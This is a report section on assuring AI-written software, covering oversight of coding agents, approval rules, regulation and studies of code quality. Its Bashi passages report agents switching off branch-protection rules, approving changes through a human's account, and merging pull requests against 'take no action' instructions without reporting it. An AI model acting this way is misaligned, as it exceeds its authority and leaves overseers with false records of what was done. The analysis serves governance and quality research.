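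Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe a person who had to depend on AI reviewers in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. She operated a healthcare practice's software, which agents had written for her. She had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the system alone. It supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and ran access controls, backups and audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

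At the start of each session, the coding agent reread a rulebook, the open tasks and the instructions for recurring jobs. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent's code went through automated tests and then to a separate reviewing agent that hadn't seen the development conversation. The operator tried the result on a private staging copy before deciding whether to release it.

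She could also have fresh agents run wider audits. For difficult decisions, she consulted a "council" of models from several companies, which answered the same question without seeing one another's replies. When someone confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it, searched for similar ones and added a regression test where appropriate.

The operator delegated building and most of the technical review but kept control over anything with lasting consequences. Nothing reached the live system without her approval. She also decided which lessons the agents could add to their permanent instructions, because a bad lesson would affect every later session. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing patients' live data.

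She didn't trust a test just because it passed. Like Twill's team, she had the fault recreated to confirm that the test caught it. Ferris and Bonilla then compared her full set of checks with four outside security references, including the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of risks to web applications. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without training, but it shows only that relevant checks existed, not that the platform was secure. The references are also public, so the models may have learned them during training.

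The most serious problems arose in the checks themselves. Several backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks failed to run and 78 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks had passed. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

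Staging worked well for features the operator could try herself. She couldn't see a backup or an audit in the same way, so a reassuring report was often all she had. From these incidents, Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions to ask about any check:

1. Does it observe the outcome people want, or only something easier to measure?
2. Is there evidence that it ran?
3. Do missing or empty results stay visible?
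4. Are its powers limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately cause harm?

The same questions apply to an AI code reviewer. If Anthropic's reviewer crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and doesn't retry, and its result on GitHub is still "neutral". The error appears in the check's title, but a developer who looks only for comments could mistake an unfinished review for a clean one.

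This is a single case, and the operator helped create both the software and its oversight process, so her account may be too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla had no comparison project and don't claim that the process reduced defects or met health-privacy law. All the agents that wrote and reviewed the code were Claude models. The council included models from Google and OpenAI, but the operator consulted it only on difficult decisions, so a blind spot shared by the coding and reviewing agents could have gone unnoticed in everyday changes.

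## Who approves an agent's change, and who answers for it?

The healthcare operator let agents build and review her software, but nothing went live until she approved it. Most companies have a similar rule, usually requiring approval from someone other than the author. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that agents weaken such rules because companies designed them for authors who can answer questions about a change later, which an agent can't do once its session ends.

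Agents can also both write and approve the same change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customers' data, and wanted its GitHub records to show who had approved each change.

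Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main codebase, not counting routine updates by a bot. Each had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so one agent may have written the change and another approved it, although the records list two people.

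Manji made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person considered. This evidence comes from one small company, as described by the person who directed its agents, but any team whose agents use people's accounts will have the same gap in its records.

Proposals for governing agents' changes differ in detail, but most of them come down to five working rules:

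- Match the approval to the damage a change could do and how hard it would be to undo.
- Keep the power to release a change away from the agent that proposes it.
- Give each agent only the access its task needs.
- Record where a change came from and what evidence supported it.
- Name a person who answers for it.

### Grading approval by risk

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) set out how to design agents for regulated settings, with examples from public administration. They separate what an agent can do from how much it does without a person, and give each five levels. An agent that works alone gives people fewer chances to correct it, so it should have less power to cause harm. For example, an agent that only reads new legislation and writes summaries can run unattended, while one that files contracts should wait for approval.

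They treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A director's signature doesn't make a payment any easier to recall. A team can sometimes make an action easier to undo through "write staging", in which the agent writes a draft that takes effect only when someone promotes it to the official record. A pull request stages code in this way, but not any data the code changes after release.

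Reversibility can be hard to judge. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They count the email as reversible because the recipient can correct a mistake. That is reasonable for a misdirected invoice, but if the wrong department reads a medical record, a correction doesn't undo the disclosure.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, turns similar ideas into three tiers for banks and other regulated companies:

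- **Tier 1** covers functions that a regulator considers strategic, such as approving loans. A person approves the agent's plan before it writes any code, then approves the release.
- **Tier 2** covers other changes that affect customers. The agent writes and tests the code alone, but a person approves the release.
- **Tier 3** covers low-risk internal changes, which go out automatically and are subject to monitoring.

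Kang estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed agents provide, but the estimate comes from a model, and no company has tried the scheme. A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if other conditions hold and the compliance team agrees. By the calculation used for StrongDM's scenarios, 20 clean deployments are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Another condition is that reviewers reject fewer than 5% of the changes, but this is always met when reviewers approve everything.

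### Three changes to the shop

Suppose an agent proposes three changes to the online shop. It corrects a misspelling on the delivery page, raises the limit for automatic refunds from £30 to £100, and replaces the database column that stores customers' addresses.

Kang's algorithm would probably put the first two in the same tier, because both directly affect customers. The migration is irreversible and involves personal data, but the algorithm could release it without human approval if someone labels the customer database "internal", because it checks for those risks only in systems that support customers indirectly. This is probably a mistake in the algorithm, since Kang's description of tier 3 requires every risk to be low.

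The algorithm also stops at the first rule that applies. An internal tool one step away from the loan-approval code goes into tier 1, but if customers can use the tool too, it drops to tier 2. This contradicts Kang's theorem that higher risk never leads to less oversight. A team could fix this by checking every rule and applying the strictest result. It could also require a person to approve anything irreversible.

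With those repairs, and an exception for harmless text, the shop might treat the changes like this:

| Change | If it goes wrong | Who releases it | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | Another edit fixes it | The pipeline, automatically | A check that only approved text files changed |
| Refund limit | The old limit can return, but the money is gone | The head of payments, who also approves the rule before the agent starts | Tests at £100 and £100.01, written from the requirement |
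| Address column | Deleted addresses may be unrecoverable | The database's owner, once for the copy and again for the deletion | A rehearsal on restored data and a count of affected rows |

The agent shouldn't decide which row its change belongs in. Changing "free delivery over £50" to "free delivery from £50" alters what the shop has promised its customers, even though it looks like a wording correction. The pipeline can set the route based on which files changed, and the automatic route can exclude any page with prices or legal terms.

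Staging a change can reduce its risk before anyone has to approve it. In the migration, the agent adds a new column and copies the addresses into it, but leaves the old column in place for a month so the shop can switch back. Deleting the old column is then a separate change, and only that change needs the strictest approval.

### Keeping agents away from the controls

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority in a release pipeline. An agent with data-plane authority can write a fix or rerun a test. An agent with control-plane authority can change the pipeline itself, including who has to approve a release and which failures trigger a rollback. A bad change from an agent with only data-plane authority still has to pass the pipeline's checks, whereas an agent with control-plane authority can remove those checks for that change and every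 later one.

Barnes and colleagues examined publicly documented systems and found none that let an agent change these controls without a person's approval. They warn that this limit could erode as agents' permissions are extended a little at a time. In steps that each seem sensible on their own, a team might let an agent repair tests, then edit the files that decide which tests run, then adjust the rollback threshold.

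At Bashi, agents already had this authority in practice, because they used an account with administrator rights. On 25 September, an agent session switched off the rule that bound administrators. The session and its helpers merged nine pull requests, and it restored the rule about two hours later. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Later bypasses followed a recorded emergency procedure, so these agents weren't necessarily acting against Manji's wishes. But the login that let them approve changes also let them suspend the approval rule. Barnes and colleagues relied on vendors' documentation, which describes how products are meant to work and wouldn't reveal an arrangement like this.

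Written instructions didn't reliably limit the agents either. In August, an agent told to research and report but take no action merged two pull requests. Its report didn't mention the merges, so Manji learned of them from a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text that a later session might not receive.

Adding a second agent isn't enough to separate the agent that proposes a change from the authority that releases it. Kang's scheme forbids an agent to approve its own release, but approval from a different agent session could satisfy that rule, as happened at Bashi. According to Manji, GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards a project's required number since September. Giving agents their own accounts doesn't solve this by itself, because the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests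 also lets it submit reviews.

Manji proposes listing only people as code owners and requiring an owner's approval for each change. Agents can comment, and can merge a change once a person has approved it, but only people can alter the protection settings. The design is sensible, but Bashi hadn't yet put it into practice when Manji wrote the paper, so the paper has no results for it.

### Evidence and a named owner

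An approval is useful only if it applies to the version that is merged. On 14 October, a Bashi agent merged seven stacked pull requests, each built on the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in the stack, so six of the seven went through with approvals for an earlier version. Their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. No faulty code reached customers as a result, because these were working branches, and the combined change was approved and tested again before it joined the main codebase. But the history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead, so an auditor reading it would not see that an agent made them.

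Two weeks earlier, a merge script had recorded four changes as passing their tests when they hadn't, because it read GitHub's overall status instead of the required test's result. The team fixed the script to look for that test on the exact version it is about to merge.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that tests from the agent that wrote the code are useful during development but shouldn't count as evidence for a release. Riskier code should need more independent evidence, as it does in aircraft software. A login rule might need tests that catch a planted fault in every access check, and a text formatter only a few examples. The person deciding on the release should also see the evidence behind a failed check. In the paper's experiments, independent tests blocked some correct programs, nearly always because the tests were invalid.

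The record also needs to name a person who can explain why the change went ahead. That person doesn't have to read every line, but the team should agree on what an approval means. One Bashi engineer used agents to read the changes and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. This divides the work clearly, but GitHub records the approval the same way it would if the engineer had read the changes carefully or an agent had made the decision. An auditor can rely on the person's decision only if it comes through an account that no agent can use.

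### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers after failures on its shopping site, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss those incidents.

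Amazon disputes this account. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

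The claim about senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes remains disputed, but there is better support for a narrower change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff about temporary "controlled friction" for changes to roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the same number of systems. Both reports are compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra steps apply to every change in those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.

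Amazon confirms that it tightened its approval requirements after an earlier incident in its cloud business involving Kiro, its AI coding assistant. It blames the incident on misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause the same problem with any developer tool. The new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production.

### Scrutiny or just a queue?

If Amazon's account of the March incidents is right, having senior engineers read every line of AI-written code would not have prevented any of them. A second person might have known that the wiki was out of date, but would have been involved only if the rule also covered actions based on an AI tool's advice.

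Even when sign-off covers the right changes, its value depends on how many there are. Suppose a senior engineer has two hours a day for approvals and colleagues submit 20 AI-assisted changes, so the engineer has six minutes for each. A fairly typical agent-assisted pull request at Bashi changed 922 lines, which would mean reading about 150 lines a minute. If the rule covers only the two changes that touch critical systems, the engineer has an hour for each, which is enough to run the code and ask questions. Amazon reportedly limited its sign-off requirement to 335 systems, which makes more sense than requiring sign-off for all AI-assisted changes, because that would probably lead to long waits or quick approvals.

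Repetition is a problem too. Amazon's top security engineer argues that human approval of AI systems' actions breaks down because people are inconsistent (reported in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Bainbridge described the same difficulty in plant operators.

In Bashi's figures, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours after the team began enforcing approval. Reviewers asked for changes in 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%. The team also changed its tests and began merging changes one at a time in the same weeks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of approval. Merges per week nearly tripled over the same period despite the longer wait.

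Both engineers found that review helped when they tested a change against something outside the pull request, such as real financial data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the code. One engineer found a test that had passed in the pipeline but failed in three out of five runs on their own computer. A company that wants scrutiny from its senior engineers could therefore ask them to record one such check, rather than just click "approve".

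It should also forbid conditional approvals. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix.

### What existing rules require

None of the four sets of rules below was written specifically for coding agents. Some regulate how companies check software, while others deal mainly with what happens when it fails.

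| Rules | What they require | Status | Could an AI reviewer satisfy them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The directive doesn't require code review, and a clean review doesn't excuse a defect |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers keep products secure and report serious security problems | Reporting began on 11 September 2026; most other duties start in December 2027 | It could do much of the testing, but the company remains responsible |
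| US FDA guidance on computer software assurance | Makers of medical devices check their production and quality software in proportion to risk | Final since September 2025, but not binding | It could help with testing, but the recommended record names the person who did the assessment |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card standard | Companies review custom software for vulnerabilities before release | Version 4.0.1, published in 2024 | Probably, as an automated review, but it can't replace every human approval |

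The payment-card standard is the most specific about code review. If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the result before release. A manager here is anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. An agent could write the code and a person could review it, but a second person would still have to approve it.

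These conditions apply only to manual reviews, so a company could use an automated reviewer. Changes to live systems would still need documented approval by authorised parties. An AI reviewer could look for vulnerabilities in the shop's refund code, but the shop would need to show who had authority to release the change. An approval that an agent submitted through a manager's account would be weak evidence of who had that authority.

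The FDA's guidance covers software that device makers use in their factories and quality systems, such as a program that controls a sterilising machine, but not software inside the device. It accepts informal testing without a written script for low-risk functions and recommends more rigorous testing if a failure could endanger patients. So a regulator already accepts grading checks by risk, though in a different setting from agents' code changes.

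Under SOC 2, the standard for Bashi's audit, companies are expected to authorise, test and approve changes, but a second person doesn't have to approve them. Bashi chose to require a second person's approval. Manji expects an auditor to mistake the agent-submitted approvals for the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose them in the description the company gives its auditor. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. No auditor has yet judged whether such approvals are acceptable.

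Since September, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). An AI reviewer could help find the fault and draft the report, but the company would still be responsible if it missed the deadline.

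### Has the law fallen behind?

The Stanford Law School essay on StrongDM argues that the law on liability, disclosure and contracts wasn't ready for software that no person has reviewed. If a hidden error in agent-written access software caused harm, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable. A truthful description of how agents built and tested the software would mean little to customers, who have no standard to judge it by. The contracts still contain the disclaimers that companies used when people wrote and reviewed the code.

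One could reply that the company selling the software is already responsible. Kang points out that a bank remains responsible for the code it runs, whoever or whatever wrote it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) supports this reply for some kinds of harm, because it treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Suppose an app for people with diabetes recommends a dangerous insulin dose because an agent misread the specification. An injured user would have to prove that the app was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone had been careless, so it wouldn't matter whether a person had read the code.

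The directive also deals with part of the contract problem by preventing a manufacturer from using a disclaimer to escape liability to the injured person. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume the product was defective. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later software update introduces, which matters when agents release updates every day.

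However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whom the shop wrongly charged for delivery would have to rely on contract or consumer law to get the money back. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

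Stanford's example also falls largely outside the directive. StrongDM's customers are businesses. If its software let a dismissed employee into a customer's database, the customer would probably lose mainly business data, staff time and sales. The customer's right to compensation would depend mostly on its contract with StrongDM, including the old disclaimers. So the essay is right that, for business software, contracts still largely decide who bears the loss, though this was also true when people wrote the code.

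No rule in the table was designed for a factory without human reviewers, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the finished product no matter who wrote it. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that no regulatory framework addresses this way of producing software. The Act classes software that manages identities and privileged access, such as StrongDM's, as "important". From December 2027, a company that sells such a product in the EU will need an outside assessment unless it follows recognised European standards or certification schemes. This partly solves the disclosure problem, because customers won't have to rely only on a satisfaction score that the company calculated itself. But the assessment covers cybersecurity, not whether the software does everything else a customer needs.

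The essay also suggests that companies could offer new warranties based on how many scenarios the software passes or how closely its test copies match the real services. No company had done this when the essay appeared. Insurers have little experience of software that no human has reviewed, and investors might see such a warranty as an unnecessary risk. A warranty based on a satisfaction score would also share the score's weaknesses. Customers would probably benefit more from a promise about results, such as a payment whenever a deactivated account can still open a database.

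A company can be liable for a failure that nobody there understands. Stanford's essay describes this lack of understanding as the greatest danger of the software factory, because people who have stopped reading code may lose the ability to diagnose a failure. A company with good records and a named owner can at least find the change, the request behind it and the evidence that supported its release. Without those records and that owner, it might spend much of the 72 hours before its full notification is due working out which agent made which change.

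## Does quality hold after agent-written code is merged?

A record of who approved a change helps after something fails, but a company also needs to know how often its changes fail and whether agents have increased that rate. Researchers have begun to study this by following code for months after it is merged. Agent-written code probably needs somewhat more repair than human-written code, but the evidence is fragile and the results vary enormously between projects. In companies, the increased number of changes may matter more, because each one can fail.

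### What researchers count

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects that reach users | Faults that customers or monitoring reveal after release | Leaves out faults nobody notices |
| Reverts | Changes that the team undoes | Teams often repair a faulty change instead |
| Change failure rate | The share of releases that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback | Depends on how many changes go into each release |
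| Corrective maintenance | Later changes that repair faults | Someone has to work out why a developer made each change |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a tool finds without running the program | Many are harmless |
| Line survival | How long a line of code stays as it was | People improve good code and leave bad code alone |

Suppose an agent's free-delivery rule goes live and wrongly excludes orders of exactly £50. When a customer complains, the fault counts as a defect that reached users. A developer then changes "more than" to "at least", which counts as corrective maintenance and means the original line didn't survive. There is no revert, because the team doesn't undo the whole change, and the team may not class one complaint as a failed release. A static-analysis tool won't flag the line. If the shop later moves the £50 into a settings file, the corrected line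 won't survive either, although nothing was wrong with it.

Studies of line survival usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line nobody has changed yet will change in the next short period, such as a day. The hazard ratio divides the hazard for agents' lines by the hazard for people's lines. At 1, both change at the same rate. At 1.5, an agent's line is 50% more likely to change on any given day, and at 0.8 it is 20% less likely. If the ratio stays constant over time, it converts into shares of lines like this:

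share of agents' lines changed = 1 − (1 − share of people's lines changed)^ratio

If 10% of people's lines have changed after six months and the ratio is 1.5, then 14.6% of agents' lines have changed. The method also works for recent code, because it counts an unchanged line merged two months before the study ends as two months without a change, rather than as a line that lasted.

### Similar amounts of change, but more repairs

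Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Each project had received pull requests from agents in at least three different months and also had contributions from people. For each added line, they looked for the later commit that changed or deleted it and classified that commit's purpose. They compared lines within the same project and adjusted for file type, since documentation and program code change for different reasons.

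Agents' lines changed about as often as people's. Their estimated rate of change was 11% higher (hazard ratio 1.11), with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. But agents' lines needed corrective maintenance at a 46% higher rate, mainly because of bug fixes. That estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 108%. In a second statistical model of the same data, the increase was 49%.

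Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people, a small absolute gap of 13 lines in every 1,000. The number of lines doesn't measure the harm, though, since a single line is enough to cause the £50 fault.

Xia and Miller also ran security scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Per changed line, agents introduced 14% more warnings about weaknesses in the code and 51% more of the most serious ones. In the files that list a project's outside packages, they introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities per line. The warnings are not confirmed weaknesses, because scanners raise false alarms. But false alarms alone would explain the gap only if agents' code triggered more of them.

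People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. At the project level, when agents' share of the codebase was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. For example, if 20% of commits were corrective at the lower share, about 21.3% would be at the higher share. The result was almost the same when counting only commits by people.

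The comparison may understate the difference, because some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace. It could also overstate the difference if teams gave agents the parts of a program most likely to need repairs.

### Does skipping review make things worse?

Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, then tested whether six project characteristics explained the differences. The finding most relevant to quality assurance is that for every 10-point rise in the share of pull requests merged without review, the maintenance burden of agents' code, relative to that of people's code in the same project, was about 6% higher.

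"Maintenance burden" here includes changes made for any reason, such as adding a feature, so the result doesn't show that unreviewed code contained more bugs or that review prevents repairs. The unreviewed share also covers all of a project's pull requests, not just those from agents.

Even for maintenance in general, this is only an association. A small team might use agents to build a prototype while people maintain an older, stable part of the product. It might merge the agents' changes without review because nobody depends on the prototype yet, and rewrite that code every week. The agents' code would then change much sooner than the code people wrote, but requiring review wouldn't necessarily alter that. Causation could even run the other way, if teams skip review because they expect to rewrite an agent's code soon.

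The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 12% per 10 points, and the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weaker testing was also linked to a higher burden, though the link wasn't statistically significant. Their own estimate seems to show the opposite, since projects where tests made up more of the changed files had a higher burden. That result wasn't significant either, so it is weak evidence about testing.

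### The same lines measured 88 ways

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests merged before August 2025 in 215 public projects, and tracked those lines to the end of that year.

A researcher must decide, for example, whether moving a line counts as changing it, whether to include code that tools generate, and whether to give equal weight to each line or to each pull request. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 combinations of such choices, called specifications. Half covered agents that a developer directs (Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex), and half covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks.

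| Agents | Kept longer than people's code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directed by a developer | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For the developer-directed agents, estimated survival was longer in 42 of the 44 specifications. The size of the difference depended on the specification, though, and the effect came mostly from Copilot.

Devin's result was much less stable. Its hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally and 1.19 when every pull request counted equally. The two differ because one pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers later changed only 4.8% of the lines in it. For example, if an agent submits one pull request of 9,000 lines that nobody touches and nine of 100 lines each that people rewrite completely, people have changed only 9% of its lines but 90% of its pull requests, and a manager who saw only one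 of these figures would get the wrong impression.

Treating every changed line as independent evidence can also make results look more certain than they are, because a single commit that reformats a folder might change 10,000 lines at once. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared code across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did after they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

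Longer survival doesn't prove better quality. Code from the developer-directed agents was more often in new files and tests, which tend to go longer before being changed. People may also avoid changing code they don't understand. A fault can also survive because nobody notices it. Most of the planted faults that Charoosaei and colleagues followed through later versions of three Python projects survived this way.

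### When is a change a repair?

The 49% figure for corrective maintenance depends on knowing why developers changed each line, which researchers usually infer from the commit message. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a message beginning "fix: update PHP SDK code style". A keyword rule would classify this commit as a repair because the message contains "fix", but the commit only restyled the code.

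Another study repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data with two kinds of classifier. When the classifier applied keyword rules first, agents' code received corrective maintenance at a 32% lower rate than people's code. When language models classified the commits, the rate for agents' code was 37% higher than for people's code. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The language models' result deserves more weight than the keyword rules' result, and it was also closer to the original finding. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the language models scored about 0.7 against human labels, much the same as two people labelling the same commits. The keyword rules scored only 0.38. Xia and Miller had also used rules first, with a language model for unclear cases, but their classifier scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so their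 rules may have been better.

Another comparison weakens the case that agent-written code needs more repairs. After correcting for the classifiers' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that modified code were repairs, both for code written by agents and for code written by people. However, they also describe a study of 218 projects by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in which agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need a confirmed fix within 30 days, with an odds ratio of 1.62. If 10% of people's pull requests needed such a fix, that ratio would mean about 15% of agents' did.

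A moderate increase in bug fixing therefore remains the most plausible reading, but a team shouldn't plan around a figure as precise as 46%.

### Five agents and their reverts

Combining results from different agents can hide large differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with pull requests by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. The table shows how often a revert followed within 90 days of the merge.

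| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed clearly from people's. Codex's low rate may partly reflect where developers used it. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that also used agents, while the agents' pull requests came from a wider set of 2,807 projects. Kraishan identified reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. That search could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it would miss cases where a team rewrote the code without mentioning a revert.

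The security results conflict with Xia and Miller's. Kraishan searched for patterns such as passwords written directly into code and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also larger, which left more room for a suspicious pattern. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's.

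The size of the change also explains much of the variation between agents in *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), which examined 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on the code before and after each merge. When they divided the number of new warnings by the number of changed lines, the differences between agents mostly disappeared.

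About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new warning. Nearly nine in ten warnings concerned maintainability problems such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 were classed as bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of inputs, which can crash a program. Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes for comparison, so their results show what to check in agents' fixes but not whether agents do worse than people.

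### Before and after a project adopts agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared whole projects before and after they began using agents. They used difference-in-differences, which adjusts for the change in similar projects that didn't adopt agents. If, for example, warnings rise from 100 to 130 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect is an increase of about 18% (130/110) rather than 30%, because some of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

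| Change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | The project already used an AI code editor (117 projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity here measures how hard a program's logic is to follow. The estimates for warnings and complexity adjust for the size of the codebase, so growth alone shouldn't explain them. Projects that already used an AI editor seem to have fared worst, with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed.

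The method assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar trends if the adopters had not started using agents. But in the projects with AI editors, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent. Something else may therefore have caused part of the increase, such as a major new feature that also prompted the team to try an agent. More complex code also carries a risk of future faults, but the increase in complexity doesn't show that more faults occurred.

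### Why the studies disagree

Some of the results are compatible, because agent-written code can need more repairs than human-written code even when more of it survives. Suppose an agent and a person each add 1,000 lines to the shop's software. After six months, developers have repaired 40 of the agent's lines and changed another 100 for other reasons, which leaves 860 as written. They have repaired 27 of the person's lines and changed another 150 for other reasons, which leaves 823.

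Other conflicts come from differences in which agents wrote the code. Codex opened about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's data, so combined results for agents mostly reflect Codex. Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained use of agents, and their data run to the end of May 2026, about seven months beyond Kraishan's and five months beyond those of Rahman and colleagues. These differences may also explain a large disagreement about who maintains the code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the later changes to agents' lines, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that people made almost 88% of the commits that changed such code. The disagreement remains when lines are counted instead of commits, but developers may have been giving agents more of the maintenance by 2026.

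The project matters most. In one project that Rahman and colleagues examined, developers later changed 17% of the lines written by developer-directed agents and 93% of the lines written by people. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's. A team can't tell from a published average which project it resembles, so it would learn more by comparing agents' changes with people's changes of similar size in its own codebase.

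Most of these results also cover only merged code, although Kraishan's search for security patterns included unmerged pull requests. Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so a comparison of merged code covers the agents' better work. That is the right comparison for judging what ends up in a product, but it doesn't show how reliable agents would be if a team merged everything they submitted.

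### What happens in companies

Public projects seldom show whether a fault disrupted paying customers, but Google's DORA programme has asked people in companies about this for years. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, including interviews. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput (more changes or faster delivery) and lower stability (more failures and unplanned repairs).

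Google Cloud's (2025) explanation for the result is that AI speeds up coding, which exposes weaknesses later in development. Without strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback, more changes make software less stable. Teams with systems made of loosely connected parts benefit more, presumably because they can test and release one part without waiting for the rest.

This explanation is plausible because, as with Twill's nightly checks, the faster a team merges, the more changes it adds on top of a fault before a slow test reveals it. But the survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, because it relied on self-reports and companies that already had unstable releases might have been keener to try AI. Faros presents its figures to counter DORA's view that good engineering foundations offer protection, though its incident data have the problems described earlier.

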